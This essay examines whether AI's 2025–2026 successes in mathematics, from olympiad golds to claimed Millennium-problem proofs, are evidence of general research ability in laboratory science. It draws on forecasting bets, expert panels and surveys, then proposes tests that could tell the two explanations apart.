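The best-documented recent case is a disagreement between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In early 2022 Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

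In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote down in advance how losing might change his forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump to overwhelming capability, from 30% to 50%. He said a gold medal wouldn't be much evidence about deep facts about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of theorem proving. He also didn't think it would be much evidence about extrapolating trends, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

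Going from 25% to 40% implies a likelihood ratio of 2, far more than the 8/7 in the example. But Christiano was asking how soon powerful AI would arrive, rather than what was driving progress. An unexpectedly early success in mathematics can be evidence that AI is advancing quickly in general, which can raise a forecast for science. The example is therefore too pessimistic for anyone who was also unsure how fast AI was advancing. This reasoning applies only to the extent that mathematics and laboratory science speed up for the same reasons, such as more computing power.

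Two systems reached gold in July 2025, and Christiano later confirmed that a prediction market on the question should resolve as yes. Both missed the sixth problem, which was the hardest under his rules and which he had given less than a 4% chance. He had said that a gold without the hardest problem would move him in the same direction but somewhat less, so his rule implies a figure between 25% and 40%.

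Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how much credit the winner should get. Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, so one natural rule would double his weight relative to Christiano's in future disputes. A commenter replied that a factor of 1.05 would be more sensible because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. After the result, another commenter wrote that they had lost track of the underlying disagreement.

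*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post from 2023, draws a much bolder conclusion from the same contest. It suggests that once AI beats humans at mathematics, nothing else fundamental will be left, which is almost exactly the 1958 claim about chess.

### Who changed their minds?

After the gold medals and the open problems of 2026, few people published forecasts for science that can be compared with their earlier statements. Timothy Gowers came closest, but his forecast was about mathematics. In his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), he considered whether AI might still be unable to find proofs that need a long series of hints. He bet that progress in AI mathematics wasn't about to plateau.

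In September, on the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, he said he guessed that a model capable of this "will be capable of doing lots of other things", as Mint's *Why should we care that AI is suddenly insanely good at math?* reports. He was talking about whether mathematicians still have a role, so he may have meant more mathematics rather than science.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecast for AI in general. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update. According to its title, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, so the forecast is mainly about software research, where computers can run many of the experiments.

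Some people saw the same results and didn't change their forecasts much. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), an October essay by a mathematician, reports AI-generated claims about four Millennium problems in a single month. But it also describes mathematics as the area of science that AI has affected most, and says AI may not surpass people at every task anytime soon. It also argues that proving theorems isn't the main purpose of mathematics. For example, Niels Abel's proof that no general formula solves fifth-degree equations is essentially forgotten, while Évariste Galois's way of thinking about the same problem transformed algebra.

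A small survey supports the same conclusion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, when OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. Of these researchers, 52.4% said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) still needs a fundamental breakthrough, although 22.3% said that it already exists. The survey had no earlier round, so it can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

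### Forecasts from the same people

Comparing what the same people expected of mathematics and of science is more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes it as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. In August and September 2025, just after the olympiad golds, 277 of them answered questions about AI in science. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these median forecasts.

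| Question | 2027 | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI (3% in 2022) | – | about 30% | – |

The experts disagreed sharply about the Millennium problems. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave a probability of at least 95%, and the least confident tenth gave 10% or less. Many of those with high forecasts pointed out that mathematics is verifiable. If they were right for that reason, their success is evidence that AI benefits from easy checking, and it gives no reason to expect the same in biology. Those with low forecasts often said that a solution would require deep conceptual breakthroughs, but the Navier–Stokes proof built on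 an existing method and seems not to have needed any.

Mathematics has clearly advanced faster than these forecasts predicted, but the official scoring may not show it. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. OpenAI released its proof in September 2026, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as no. Anyone scoring the panel mechanically will then conclude that the experts' 10% was too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a forecaster with an unusually accurate record, says he noticed the rule and gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

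The median forecast on a small question on the forecasting site Metaculus moved in the wrong direction. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI system working independently will settle a Millennium problem and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median answer was December 2033. By June 2026, after the unit-distance result and three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement, it was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered by then, so this shows little about forecasters in general.

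Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress in mathematics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Those forecasters had a recent trend to extend, whereas no such trend existed for Millennium problems.

We don't know whether the scientific forecasts have moved, because by June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated its drug and publication questions. It had repeated only its question about how important AI will be to society by 2040. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, on a scale that runs up to 10. They answered the second time between 20 April and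 11 May, before the unit-distance proof, so the increase can't be a response to that proof or to anything later. Some panellists may have had the smaller results of early 2026 in mind, but no evidence links the increase to mathematics in particular.

The panel's publication forecast, a rise from 3% to 30% in eight years, requires the share of papers that are AI-related to grow by about 33% a year. For a rough comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26% on 2024. The two sources define AI-related papers differently and one year proves little, but on this evidence scientists aren't taking up AI faster than the panel expected.

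The forecast for the drug question could hardly have changed yet. One panellist pointed out that approval typically takes more than ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III trials, the last stage before approval. Sales in 2027 will therefore depend on drugs that companies began developing long before the current models existed. Trefethen (2026) says in *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* that only mathematics can pose a problem and settle it unambiguously a century later. This helps explain why the panel's scientific questions are about sales and publications, which are slow or indirect measures of what AI can do.

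An older series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts has the same weakness. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round, in which AI researchers expected machines to take more than 40 years to prove publishable theorems routinely, but about 15 to work out the laws of a simulated world from their own experiments. So they thought a simple kind of science would come well before research mathematics. Mathematics has beaten its forecast by far more than the simulated-world task has. But a computer can run and check a simulated world, just as it can check a proof, so neither item concerns a real laboratory.

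Answers in the latest survey round depended heavily on the wording of the question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, before any of the mathematical results that might have changed them, and published them in September 2026.

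### Cheap reasoning and scarce evidence

DeBardeleben uses mathematics as a guide to science in a different way. He assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better, faster and more cheaply than people, leaving aside whether or when this will happen. He then asks what would hold science back.

He answers that four things would become scarce: choosing worthwhile questions, getting physical access to instruments and samples, working out which claims the evidence supports, and having someone accountable decide what to do about them. He calls this the scarcity inversion. Mathematics gives an early view of it because the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks can all be inside a computer. OpenAI's October release created a backlog by producing candidate theorems much faster than people could review, correct and absorb them, even though no one had to measure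 anything. Stanford HAI finds a similar gap across the sciences between what AI can propose and what scientists can test, and clearing that backlog takes experiments as well as readers.

DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own view. Choosing questions and validating claims both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make those easier too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task needs something reasoning can't supply, such as a new measurement or public authority, which has to come from an institution.

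His reply is convincing about measurements, but he doesn't say how many a discovery needs. A model whose hypotheses are usually right needs far fewer experiments than one that guesses, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed. His argument that authority limits automation is weaker. Institutions could let software choose routine experiments while a named person remains responsible for the programme, and he himself expects the boundary to move as evidence about such systems accumulates.

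If he is right, slow progress in the laboratory is weak evidence that a model lacks general research ability, because even a brilliant model would have to wait for cells to grow. To tell the two explanations apart, we should look more at how often a model is right per experiment than at how many discoveries AI has made.

### Results that would separate the explanations

The thresholds below are judgement calls. Results between them would leave the question open.

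| Test | Favours general research ability | Favours cheap exact checking |
|---|---|---|
| An outside laboratory blind-tests 100 hypotheses from a model and 100 from specialists | The model has at least as many confirmed | The model has fewer than half as many confirmed |
| A language model and an ordinary optimization program use the same robots to reach the same target | The model needs at most a fifth as many experiments | The model needs at least four-fifths as many |
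| A model and specialists predict the outcomes of 400 unfinished ecology experiments | The model is right at least 10 percentage points more often | The model is right no more often than the specialists |
| A company's new model gains at least 15 points on hard mathematics, then takes a science test nobody has trained for | It gets right at least a third of what its predecessor got wrong | It gets right less than a twentieth |
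| The first 100 AI-discovered drugs finish Phase II trials, which test whether a drug works in patients | At least 50 succeed | No more than 30 succeed, about the usual rate |

The first test is the strongest. Gary Peltz's liver experiment had a similar design on a tiny scale. A full-scale version would need a second laboratory to repeat the experiments that passed. The specialists would also need as much time and access to the literature as they wanted, because otherwise the model might outperform them only by reading more.

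The second test is probably the cheapest, since companies already have the robots. Ginkgo's work with GPT-5 did not include this comparison with an ordinary program. If such a program needed about as many reactions to reach the same cost, most of the result would be due to the robots and the quick measurement.

Tests of whether AI can predict experiments are easier to arrange, because researchers are already running the experiments, but the results are harder to interpret. A model may succeed because it has read widely, as GPT-4 probably did when it forecast survey experiments. *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI can anticipate discoveries. Wu's summary is that six leading models, tested on 4,760 breakthroughs under strict knowledge cutoffs, could recognize science but not forecast it. Such a failure can also mislead,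 because people can't reliably forecast breakthroughs either. A fair test needs human forecasters working under the same conditions.

An outside group would have to write the questions for the fourth test and keep them secret. The drug test will take years, and companies could pass it by choosing diseases whose biology is already well understood. Some LEAP panellists point out that early AI-discovered drugs did well in Phase I, which mainly tests safety, but were average in Phase II.

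Anyone running one of these tests should publish every attempt, including abandoned ones. They should also write down beforehand how likely they think each outcome would be if the explanation they don't believe were true. The error in the 1958 inference from chess was in this probability.
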